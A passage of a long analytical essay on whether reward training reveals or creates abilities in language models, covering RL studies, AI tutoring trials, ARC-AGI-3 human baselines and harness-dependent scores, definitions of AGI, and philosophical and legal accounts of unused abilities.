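| What further checks showed | Problems |
|---|---:|
| The base solved it in 56 more tries | 87 |
| The difference disappeared when the models answered again | 22 |
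| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| The trained model had got some physics right that the base had not | 3 |

Two of the remaining 23 problems also held up, bringing the total to five out of 144. After subtracting problems that only the base model solved, Yang estimated that newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to a trained model's score on any of four sets.

One of Yang's 20 models was a later version of ProRL's. On physics, at the output limit used in its training, its whole gain came from finishing answers within that limit. This weakens the case for longer training but doesn't refute it. Yang counted a problem as beyond the base model only if the base had finished all eight tries. The estimate for this model would be 6.7 points if Yang also counted problems that the base never solved but sometimes hit the limit on. The tests also had no logic puzzles, which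 provided some of ProRL's best evidence.

### When training by reward builds something new

The usual method of training by reward compares the score of each attempt at a problem with the average for a group of attempts. If two attempts out of eight are right, those two score above average, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in them. If all eight are wrong, they all score the same and the model has nothing to learn from. When a model solves a problem only 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt, so the model learns little from the problems it is worst at.

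Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got round this by using a stronger model as a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the trainee could solve in 256 tries, trained it on the teacher's worked solutions, and then resumed training by reward. Across five trainees, this raised the average score with 256 tries by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary training by reward lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions seem to have taught the trainees methods they could use on other problems, much as the teacher's advice about the pencil would help Owen with more than one child.

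A model may also develop a method that it wasn't taught. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes a model trained on a language of symbols, which the researchers invented so that they knew everything the model had studied. The model first learned single replacements, such as turning "dff" into "b". It then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to make one replacement at a time on harder problems. During training by reward, it began to combine steps. For example, one rule turned "ae" into "c" and another turned "bc" into "a", and the model learned to turn "bae" straight into "a".

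On 32 problems at the two hardest levels, the base model failed in all of its 1,024 tries, while the trained model could solve problems of this kind within 16. These failures don't prove that the base model had no chance of success. If its chance were 0.1% per try, it would still fail a problem 1,024 times in a row about 36% of the time. But it would succeed within 16 tries only 1.6% of the time, so training made a very large difference either way. Lucky guessing is a poor explanation, because the researchers could check every step against the rules.

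Abdulsalam and colleagues say that the base model had the ingredients and the training built the procedures. The ingredients had to be in the right form. Models that had rarely practised several reductions in a row didn't reliably develop the shortcuts, even when they had practised as many reductions in total as the models that developed them.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with an existing language model and puzzles about simplifying logical circuits. After training by reward, the model was given 16 tries at each of 160 problems that were too long for single steps, and it solved 57. Before this training, it rarely solved any, even with 1,024 tries. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly used a simplification that its training had never shown it or required.

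However, these problems were hard because of the limit on length, and the starting models might have solved some of them step by step with more room. A child who multiplies by repeated addition can work out 17 times 6, but she can't finish a page of such sums in five minutes. Learning to multiply properly gives her the ability to finish the page in time, though she could already get each answer. Likewise, whether the trained models gained an ability to solve the problems, or only to solve them within the length limit, depends on whether the limit is part of the task.

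### Models that search for information

Some researchers expect larger gains from training when a model can use tools, because it can then learn things partway through a task. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, it first has to look up who directed the film. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested models on 100 questions of this kind, with 64 tries at each and up to five rounds of searching. The base model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81, including five that the base model had missed, but it missed one that the base model had solved.

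Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that training added new abilities, but the numbers are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of the six changes would be gains about 11% of the time. On 100 maths problems not included in the training, three became solvable and three stopped being solvable, so some of the changes are probably noise.

In *KARL* (2026), another model that searches for information had a better best result in two tries after training than its base model had in 16. The paper concludes that the training went beyond making existing answers more likely. But training could produce the same result without adding new abilities, by raising the chance of success on each try. For example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 tries. If training raised its success rate to 40%, it would have a 64% chance in two.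 To rule this out, the researchers would need to give the base model many more tries.

The results may conflict partly because the base models had been trained on different material. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that training by reward mainly refines existing abilities when a model has already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions. When the researchers used an earlier version of the model, from before it was trained on those solutions, training by reward improved the score both with one try and with 32. This explanation is only a hypothesis, and 32 tries is too few to show that the new successes were beyond the earlier model's ability. But it would help explain why Yang, whose base models had all already learned to reason at length, found so little new ability.

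### Abilities hidden during training

A model may acquire an ability before ordinary prompts can bring it out. In 2024 Core Francisco Park and colleagues studied this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, using small models that generate images. In one experiment, they trained a model on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for a small blue one, a combination of size and colour it had never seen.

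Park's team saved copies of the model throughout its training. At some stages, an ordinary request for a small blue circle failed, but the model drew one when the researchers directly adjusted its internal representation of the concepts. The ordinary request worked only after more training. The model could apparently combine the concepts before it could respond properly to the words for them.

These were toy models with simple pictures, so we can't infer how often the same thing happens in large language models. The experiment also doesn't show that an earlier copy had the ability in the fullest sense, because a user who could only type requests could not have got a small blue circle from it. What it could do depended on outside intervention, like the arm whose muscles would pull harder only after an unexpected pistol shot. But the later training probably didn't have to teach it to combine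 size and colour, only to do so on request.

### Language models as tutors

Tutoring is a useful test because language models usually answer the questions they are given, which is often wrong for a tutor. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. During four maths sessions, some pupils practised with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, others used GPT-4 with instructions to act as a tutor, and a third group had only their books and notes. All of them then took an exam without help.

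| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, ordinary version | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 with tutoring instructions | 127% higher | About the same |

Both versions had the same parameters, so the change in GPT-4's behavior came from the instructions, not from fine-tuning. Without those instructions, it often gave pupils the answers, much as Owen would take the pencil and do the sums. When told to give hints instead, it no longer seemed to harm the pupils' learning.

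However, the instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem, along with teachers' advice about common mistakes. Without this material, GPT-4 got the problems right only about half the time. An experienced maths teacher wouldn't need to be given the answers, so the trial doesn't show that GPT-4 could already tutor these pupils and only needed to be asked. It doesn't even show that GPT-4 tutored them well with the instructions, since they did no better in the exam than pupils with books. Later models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, and might only need to be asked.

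Two other trials had better results. In a trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), 194 physics students at Harvard had one lesson from an AI tutor and another in a well-designed class. The students typically learned more than twice as much from the AI tutor, and in less time. But its instructions also included step-by-step solutions, and the tests covered only what the students had just studied. A 2025 trial at five British secondary schools used LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching. Human tutors checked every message before a pupil saw it, and approved 76% with little or no change. Pupils then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils whose tutors worked without LearnLM. The trial had only 165 pupils, so chance may explain some of the difference.

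These trials show that language models can be useful tutors when given a good deal of help. To find out how much of the ability was already there, researchers could add a group whose model gets only one extra instruction, to tutor the pupil without giving away answers. If those pupils learned as much as pupils whose model also had the solutions and the teachers' advice, the instruction would have revealed an ability to tutor. If they learned much less, the tutoring had depended on the solutions and advice.

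### When to say "revealed" and when to say "created"

A change reveals an ability if the original model can use the ability when given help that an undoubted expert might also need, such as more room to write or a clear statement of the task. Training can also reveal an ability if nothing in the training could have taught it, as with demonstrations of a different task. Yang cites another example, from studies in which rewards unrelated to right answers reproduced much of the usual gain.

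Training creates an ability if the original model keeps failing across a fair range of prompts, even with enough room to work and many tries, and the trained model reliably solves new problems. The case is stronger if we can identify the method the trained model uses and see how training supplied or assembled it. The circuit puzzles come close to this standard if we treat the length limit as part of the task.

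Several cases remain undecided. Suppose a model solves a problem by valid reasoning 1% of the time, and training raises this to 60%. It seems wrong to say that training created the ability, because the model had already solved the problem, but it also seems wrong to say that training revealed it, because nobody could have relied on the model to do so before. Reporting both rates would be more informative, just as we might say that a tutor's lessons used to go well occasionally and now usually do.

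It is also unclear whether a model has an ability when it has every component but has never combined them. If it combines them the first time it is prompted to, we can treat it like the accountant whose first lesson goes well. If it needs thousands of rewarded attempts, it has probably learned something, but no obvious number of attempts separates the two cases. Park's image models could combine size and colour only when someone intervened on their internals, so whether they had the ability depends on whether such an intervention is a fair test of it.

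It is also harder to show that training created an ability than that training revealed it. One ordinary prompt that works reliably on the old model is enough to show that the ability was already there. If a hundred prompts fail, a better one may still exist, and a tester who has kept the old model can keep looking for it.

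## Are people and AI systems judged by the same standard?

A tester who keeps trying new prompts after a model has failed a hundred times is far more patient than most people are with each other. In everyday life, though, people often give each other the benefit of the doubt but don't extend it to models. The neighbour might ask the accountant to tutor his child even though she has never given a lesson. But if he tries a chatbot once and it gives the child the answers, he may conclude that chatbots can't tutor. GPT-4 gave the Turkish pupils answers too, until it was instructed to give hints.

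Researchers can make the opposite mistake. They may report a model's best score from 50 prompts, or count a problem as solved if any of 256 tries was right, and then compare the result with people who had one unpractised try each.

Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because we know well which abilities go together in people. An adult who can explain tax rules can almost certainly add up seven ones. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, mentions systems that solved college-level maths problems easily but could fail at a sum like that. Current models are much better at arithmetic, but it is still risky to assume that their abilities go together as ours do. The neighbour may therefore need more evidence about the chatbot than about the accountant. That doesn't mean the chatbot has to give a better lesson than the accountant before it counts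 as able to tutor.

### Fair tests for different minds

Firestone, a psychologist, applies the distinction between competence and performance to machines, drawing on how researchers study infants and animals. Babies may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. So psychologists showed them puppet shows in which an object seemed to float in mid-air. The babies stared at it longer than at an object resting on a surface, which suggests they expected the floating object to fall.

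Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak English, but this may be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which gave the researchers better reason to think he lacked a capacity for language.

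Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison with machines fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Image-recognition programs usually have to choose a label from a fixed list, even for a picture that looks like random noise to people. In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar choice of labels for such pictures, and they tended to pick the same labels as the machines. The machines' answers had looked bizarre partly because a person is normally free to say that the picture shows nothing.

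Language models face similar obstacles. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested the same knowledge in more and less demanding ways. To find out whether a model can tell "The keys are here" from "The keys is here", a researcher can ask it which sentence is better English or check which one it gives the higher probability. Only the first method requires the model to understand a question about grammar. Hu and Frank found that models did worse with the more demanding methods in grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning. The gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data.

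Guessing might explain part of the gap in the reasoning tasks, where the easier method let the model choose between given answers. A model that knows 30% of the answers would score 30% if it had to write them, but 65% if it chose between two options and guessed when it didn't know. A model that knows 80% would gain only ten points. But guessing can't explain the gap in grammar, because a model that guessed would score 50% by either method.

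People in a comparison sometimes get help that the model doesn't. In a 2022 paper, Andrew Lampinen re-examined a claim that language models were worse than people at sentences with clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions and a lot of training before the test, and the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people had.

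Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call the failure to notice such obstacles "auxiliary oversight". They describe a second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", which is to dismiss a model's method as not real competence because people don't do it that way. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small model had learned to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2, using sines and cosines. Children don't learn it that way, but the method works even for pairs of numbers the model wasn't trained on, so it would be unfair to deny that the model can do clock arithmetic. An unfamiliar method is a reason for doubt only if it is likely to fail on other questions that the ability should cover, as a list of memorised answers would.

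### When needing help is a lack of ability

These allowances can go too far. Suppose a learner drives safely only when an instructor tells her when to brake. It would be generous to call her a competent driver hindered by the instructor's silence, because deciding when to brake is part of driving. Likewise, a small model might give the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability but answer wrongly when asked which one is grammatical. That model can't yet answer questions about grammar, and its probabilities don't help a pupil who asks it those questions.

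This reply is right about the learner, but it doesn't show that all special conditions count against an agent. Help counts against an agent when it does part of the task. Nim's teachers weren't supplying any grammar when they let him use his hands. Asking whether an expert would need the same help is less useful across species, because a human expert may manage without it for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, a person can look at a picture without anyone first turning it into numbers, but that has no bearing on whether a model can solve the puzzle in the picture.

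It also helps to say exactly which ability is in dispute. The small model can distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences but can't report the difference. Once we have said both, there is little left to argue about whether it "knows grammar".

### How people did on ARC-AGI-3

These questions arise with the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of 135 games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation designed to be unlike existing games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

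ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games in its benchmark. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), about ten people attempted each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The participants were members of the public who came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and tried about nine games each. Games that failed went back to the developers for changes. The figure is 100% because ARC Prize left out or revised the games that too few people solved, so it doesn't show that most people can solve each game.

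Most people could fail a game under this rule. If each of ten testers had only a 20% chance of finishing a game, there would be a 62% chance that at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones that ARC Prize uses for its official scores. Testers finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

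Some writers have credited people with much more. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, claims that humans "reliably score >90%". This is an example of "anthropofabulation", the term *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses for judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

On the other hand, 42% may underestimate what people are able to do. Each tester had one attempt at each game, with no practice. They could play for at least 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop, but across all the games ARC Prize tried out, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes. They earned at least $115 for coming and only $5 more for each game they finished, so they may not have been doing their best, like the supermarket cashiers on an ordinary shift. Some may have given up on games they could have solved.

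The human players also brought prior knowledge to the games. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud while playing the public games. One participant thought an object was a teleport pipe from the Mario games until it didn't behave like one. About 26% of successful human attempts included a comparison with something outside the game, as did 22% of successful attempts by language models. The human players had also completed a tutorial on the controls and a practice level. Since Liu and colleagues collected only successful attempts, we can't use their data to estimate how often people succeed after this preparation.

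For each level that an AI model completes, ARC Prize divides a typical person's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, so the official score isn't the share of games solved. If a typical person needs 50 actions and the model takes 100, the model scores 25% on that level. The typical person is the median among people who *completed* the level, so those who got stuck don't count. A model that scores 100% has matched this median on every level of every game, which is much more than an average tester managed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but 48% is plausible given that only 42% of attempts reached the end.

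When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, it contrasted humans' 100% with scores below 1% for the best AI models. This compared what at least two people in a group could do with what a model did under one standard set of conditions. The comparison exaggerated the gap, but even 48% is far above the 0.5% that the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored on the private games.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

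A language model can press a key only through a harness, which is software that shows the model the grid, passes on its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. In July 2026 OpenAI argued that ARC Prize's harness had been hiding what OpenAI's models could do. The harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, and removed the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

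On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on private games. Its Standard harness let Astra carry forward whatever notes it chose to write. Its Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning and to condense long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

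| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 99.9% is the best of six results, but the worst was 96.7%, so the score depends far more on the choice of harness than on which of the six is reported.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system produced the 99.9%, whereas OpenAI is selling a model. The article is right that anyone comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol should use the Standard figures, 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. But the 62.7% also came from an assembled system, not from the model alone, since the Standard harness also controls what the model can remember.

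Harding and Sharadin would treat the two harnesses as different background conditions for the same model, so by their standard 99.9% better describes what Astra can do. We still need to check that the harness wasn't doing part of the task. ARC Prize showed how that could happen when it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves. A harness that researchers design for particular games can help in subtler ways. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

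The Provider Adapter doesn't seem to help in either of these ways. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet objects to harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark, but accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers. Keeping Astra's reasoning gives it access only to what it has already worked out. People also need to remember what they have worked out, and the testers could do so from one move to the next.

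The Standard score is still informative, because deciding what to write down is a useful skill. The score matters to a company that wants Astra to hand over unfinished work through written notes. ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, but no one knows how well people would do. To find out, ARC Prize could have people play in relay, with each person making one move and leaving notes for the next. This would be Firestone's second kind of fair comparison, and many human teams might do badly.

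The Provider Adapter may also give Astra too much help for a fair comparison with people, whose memories fade and who had no scratch pad. We also don't know how much practice Astra had. It was unlikely to have memorised the games' solutions, because the games were private, but its training may have included many similar games. If so, it was more like an experienced player than a first-time one. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it can learn such games efficiently, although the people it was compared with were beginners.

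### What counts as general intelligence

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that people may look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. Brockman and ARC Prize could disagree even if they accepted the same test results, because researchers define AGI by comparing machines with people but differ on which of a person's abilities to count.

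Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Levels of AGI* (2023) that a system's potential should count if tests show that it can do the required tasks, even if nobody has deployed it. They illustrate the gap between potential and use with the image generator DALL-E 2, which was expert in theory but might be only competent in practice because most users couldn't write good enough prompts. By the same principle, the accountant wouldn't need a job as a tutor for her ability to count, but she would have to show in a test that she can tutor. Indirect evidence alone wouldn't be enough.

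Morris and colleagues call a system competent at a task if it does at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. For writing in English, they would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Counting people's unused abilities would therefore enlarge the comparison group. Suppose an AI tutor is better than 40% of working tutors and 80% of adults who could tutor but never have. It falls below the median for working tutors. If we add three untried adults for every working tutor, it is better than 70% of the combined group and counts as competent. But we could also credit the people already in the group with their best work instead of their usual work, as with the cashiers. The median would then rise, and the system would have to do better to qualify.

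Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set a different standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its cognitive abilities. They test ten broad abilities, including mathematics, memory and visual processing, and give each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

One objection to the standard is that most people would fail it too. The mathematics tests include calculus, which many adults never learned and many others have forgotten. A blind person would lose marks for visual processing. It seems odd to say that these people lack general intelligence when people are our main example of it. A defender could reply that the standard is a threshold for AI and need not be applied to people. That is fair, but then meeting the standard can't be necessary for general intelligence.

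Counting unused abilities would answer only part of the complaint. An adult who could still do calculus but hasn't needed to since university would pass, but Hilda, who has forgotten even her fractions, wouldn't. If we passed her because she could learn calculus, nearly every adult would pass, but we would be counting a capacity to learn. A model that could do calculus only after more training should then get the same credit.

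Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not be impressed by Astra's better score. They warn against "capability contortions", in which a system's strength in one area hides a weakness in another, as when a very large working memory substitutes for the ability to store new long-term memories. GPT-5 scored zero on that ability. The Provider Adapter preserves what Astra has learned about a game while it is playing, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. A person usually remembers something about a game the day after finishing it, whereas Astra would need someone to give it the record.

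Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues question the comparison in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that humans aren't general, because evolution fitted us to a limited range of tasks. They say we seem general to ourselves partly because we tend not to notice the tasks we can't do. They suggest aiming instead for a system that can learn to surpass people at anything important people do, and can also do useful things people can't.

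Counting people's unused abilities makes humans look somewhat more general. For example, the Berkeley students who followed a chocolate scent trail across a lawn had an ability most of them would never have listed. But this still excludes tasks that no amount of trying or practice would enable a person to do, such as memorising a million random digits in an hour.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, argued against LeCun in December 2025 that human brains are extremely general because, in principle, they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun replied that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could carry out any computation, but would be hopelessly inefficient at most of them. They disagree about whether what a person could do with unlimited resources makes people general. If it does, then by the same standard a very simple computer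 is general too, since it can also carry out any computation given unlimited memory and time.

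## When should an unused ability count?

Hassabis and LeCun could both be right if "can" means something different in each of their claims. Their disagreement would then be more about which question matters than about people. Some philosophers think many disputes about unused abilities are like this, and that we can't say whether the accountant is able to tutor until we know why someone is asking.

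### Speaking Finnish

David Lewis's joke about Finnish was part of an argument for this view. He had never learned the language, but unlike an ape he had a larynx and nervous system suited to speaking it. In his 1976 account, someone can do a thing, relative to certain facts, if their doing it is compatible with those facts. Lewis could therefore speak Finnish relative to the facts about his larynx and nervous system, but he couldn't when his lack of training was also considered. The context determines which facts are relevant. A biologist comparing people with apes would be interested in his larynx, while a tourist who needed an interpreter would have to know whether he had learned Finnish.

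The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed a similar idea into what is now the standard theory of words such as "can" and "must". As Vetter (2022) explains in a review of Ann Whittle's book *Freedom & Responsibility in Context*, the theory holds that every "can" comes with an unspoken phrase beginning "in view of", and the context determines the rest of the phrase. A trombonist stranded on a desert island can truthfully say that she is able to play the trombone, in view of her training, and also that she isn't, in view of her training and the lack of a trombone. The theory therefore covers both general and specific abilities with one meaning of "can".

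On Lewis's account, adding facts can remove an ability but never supply one:

| Facts we hold fixed | Can the accountant tutor the neighbour's child this evening? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, but so can everyone else |
| Her knowledge, patience and health | Yes |
| The same, and the child is away at camp | No |
| Her knowledge, patience and health, and she will never tutor anyone | No |

If we hold fixed that someone won't do something, as in the last row, then they can't do it, which brings back the Megarian view. Lewis thought we ordinarily leave out facts about the future when we say what someone can do. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, agrees that we should usually leave them out, since otherwise we would confuse "won't" with "can't".

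Garrett also objects that logical compatibility is too weak a test, a weakness it shares with Aristotle's test. Lewis's lack of training doesn't logically rule out his speaking Finnish. My speaking Finnish is also compatible with Donald Trump's being president, but if I don't know Finnish, it would be absurd to conclude that I can speak it relative to that fact. A contextualist can avoid both problems by requiring more than compatibility. On Jaster's success view, for example, the context could pick out the relevant situations and how often the person has to succeed in them. Regardless of who was president, someone with no training would hardly ever manage to speak Finnish.

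### Does the ability change with the question?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more basic objection. Suppose someone has stolen Jane's bike. Whether "Jane can ride her bike" is true may depend on whether the speaker is thinking about her cycling skill or the missing bike. But it seems implausible that Jane's abilities depend on the interests of other people, who might be discussing her in another country without her knowledge.

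A contextualist can reply that only the meaning of "can" changes, not the facts about the person. Jane has good balance and no bike, whoever is talking about her. Someone who wants to know whether she needs cycling lessons uses "can" to ask about her balance, while someone arranging her journey to work uses it to ask about both her balance and whether she has a bike. Similarly, a woman may be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player, but her height doesn't change with the topic. Kaiserman, in *Alternative possibilities in context*, points out that "could have done otherwise" may change its meaning in this way even if the facts about who is morally responsible stay the same.

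This reply seems right, but it makes contextualism less helpful than it first appears, because the theory gives us no way to decide which question we should ask. James Van Cleve complained that, on Lewis's account, a man threatened by a crocodile can escape relative to some facts and can't relative to others, and there is nothing more to say. In practice there is usually more to say, because the man clearly wants to know whether he would get away, given his legs, the crocodile's speed and the distance between them.

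Deciding whether an unused ability counts is harder when people have conflicting purposes. A mother who wants child support may think only the father's qualifications matter, while he insists that his hatred of the work matters too. The judge needs a reason, based on what child support is for, to count some facts and ignore others. Telling the parents that each is right relative to different facts wouldn't settle the case.

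### Fasting and starving

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen had to decide which facts to count when comparing how well off people are. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he contrasts a rich person who is fasting with a destitute person who is starving. They may eat equally little, but only the first could eat more. Sen uses "functionings" for the things a person does or is, such as being well fed, and "capability" for the combinations of functionings that a person could achieve.

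He includes combinations because people often have to choose. Suppose a woman has enough money this week for either food or medicine. She can eat and she can treat her illness, but she can't do both, so a list of her separate abilities would make her look better off than she is.

A capability in Sen's sense is closer to a specific ability than to a general one. The starving person knows how to eat, but a government that credited him with that general ability would overlook his lack of food. The rich person's ability to eat counts even though she isn't using it, because Sen values the freedom to choose as well as what people choose.

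Martha Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability in *Creating Capabilities* (2011). Basic capabilities are the innate powers that make later development possible, such as a baby's power to learn a language. Internal capabilities are the skills and traits a person has developed. Combined capabilities are internal ones together with the social, political and economic conditions for using them. A critic of a dictatorship may have the internal capability to speak publicly about politics but lack the combined one because the police would stop her.

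Each kind of gap needs a different remedy. A child who hasn't learned to speak needs care and schooling, while the critic needs a change of government. If we said only that both have an unused ability to discuss politics, we wouldn't know how to help either. Nussbaum holds that a just society should secure certain combined capabilities for everyone up to some threshold, and that adults may then choose not to use them. In her terms, the accountant probably has the internal capability to tutor already, but Hilda would have to relearn fractions first.

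A government that follows Sen or Nussbaum has a problem, because surveys mostly record what people do. Someone who ate nothing on Tuesday might have been fasting or might have had no money. To find out which, an official would have to ask whether she had food at home or the money to buy it.

### Income a parent could earn

Child support usually depends on what a parent earns, so a parent could pay less by working less. Canada's Federal Child Support Guidelines, which apply when married parents divorce, therefore let a court attribute income to a parent who is intentionally unemployed or under-employed. Suppose a nurse leaves a job paying $80,000 a year to work in a bookshop for $30,000. The court may calculate her payments as if she still earned $80,000, or some other amount it considers appropriate.

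In *Drygala v. Pauli* (2002), Ontario's Court of Appeal held that parents are intentionally under-employed if they choose to earn less than they are capable of earning, even if they aren't trying to avoid paying child support. To decide what a parent could earn, courts consider factors such as age, education, experience, skills, health and available work. So a general ability to nurse isn't enough if nobody nearby is hiring nurses. A court also wouldn't normally attribute a surgeon's salary to the nurse just because she could have gone to medical school.

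The relevant ability is to keep earning, not just to do a nurse's work for an afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses fibromyalgia, which causes fatigue and chronic pain. It may be hard to name a single task that someone with fibromyalgia can't do, but the condition may still prevent her from working a 40-hour week. A court would learn very little about her earning capacity by watching her take one patient's blood pressure.

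The guidelines also make exceptions for a parent who earns less because of a child's needs, or because of her own reasonable educational or health needs. If the nurse stays at home to look after a disabled son, the court can accept that she is still able to nurse, in the same sense of "able", and yet decline to count the income she could earn by nursing. Contextualism can't explain this exception, because it depends on what we may fairly ask of someone who has the ability.

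### Blame and the ability to do otherwise

People often excuse someone by saying she couldn't have done anything else, which might mean that she lacked either the general or the specific ability to act differently. The general ability clearly isn't enough for blame. The champion swimmer with her legs tied together keeps her general ability to swim, but it would be cruel to blame her for failing to rescue somebody.

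Many philosophers think that to be responsible for not doing something, a person must at least have the general ability to do it. If John can't swim, he doesn't seem to be to blame for failing to swim out to a drowning child. Cyr and Swenson, in *Moral Responsibility without General Ability*, disagree. They imagine a golfer, Andrew, who like all golfers lacks the general ability to make a hole-in-one. After heavy rain, one green slopes down towards the hole from every direction, and Andrew sees that he would make a hole-in-one if he tried. He is far ahead and wants a closer game, so he aims for the rough. He seems responsible for not making the shot, although he could hardly ever make a hole-in-one on an ordinary green.

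A natural objection is that Andrew does have a general ability to make a hole-in-one on greens shaped like that. Cyr and Swenson reply that he is also responsible for not making a hole-in-one, described without mention of the green, and he has no general ability to make holes-in-one. Even if this reply fails, Andrew's usual record doesn't excuse him. If someone's life had depended on the shot, we would want to know why he didn't take it when he knew it would go in. Cyr and Swenson suggest that responsibility may require only an opportunity to do otherwise, or perhaps no ability to do otherwise at all.

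An example from Harry Frankfurt's 1969 work supports the second suggestion. In one version, a neuroscientist called Black secretly monitors Jones's brain and will make him vote Democrat if he is about to do anything else. Jones votes Democrat for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones seems responsible for his vote, though he couldn't have voted any other way with Black watching. Fara and others reply that Jones kept the general ability to vote differently, and that Black would only have masked it.

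Kaiserman thinks that choosing a different sense of "could" won't solve the problem. In his example, Ann's kleptomania causes her to steal Cecilia's bag. She isn't to blame, and an obvious explanation is that she couldn't help it. In a second version, Ann steals the bag for her own reasons, but if she had decided against it, her kleptomania would have made her steal it anyway. She couldn't have avoided stealing in either version, yet she is to blame in the second. The two versions differ in what caused the theft. We could invent a sense of "could have done otherwise" that takes account of the cause, but then the cause alone would determine whether she is to blame. Kaiserman thinks we accept "I couldn't help it" as an excuse because we assume it explains what the person did.

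We can test Kaiserman's explanation on unused abilities. Suppose two good swimmers are standing on a jetty while a child drowns, and each has a foot caught in a rope that she hasn't noticed. One tries to dive in and falls over. The other doesn't bother to move. Neither could have reached the child, but only the second deserves blame, because the rope isn't why she stayed put. Even so, it seems fairer to blame her for not trying than for the child's death, which she couldn't have prevented. The explanation therefore fits blame for people's decisions better than blame for the results.

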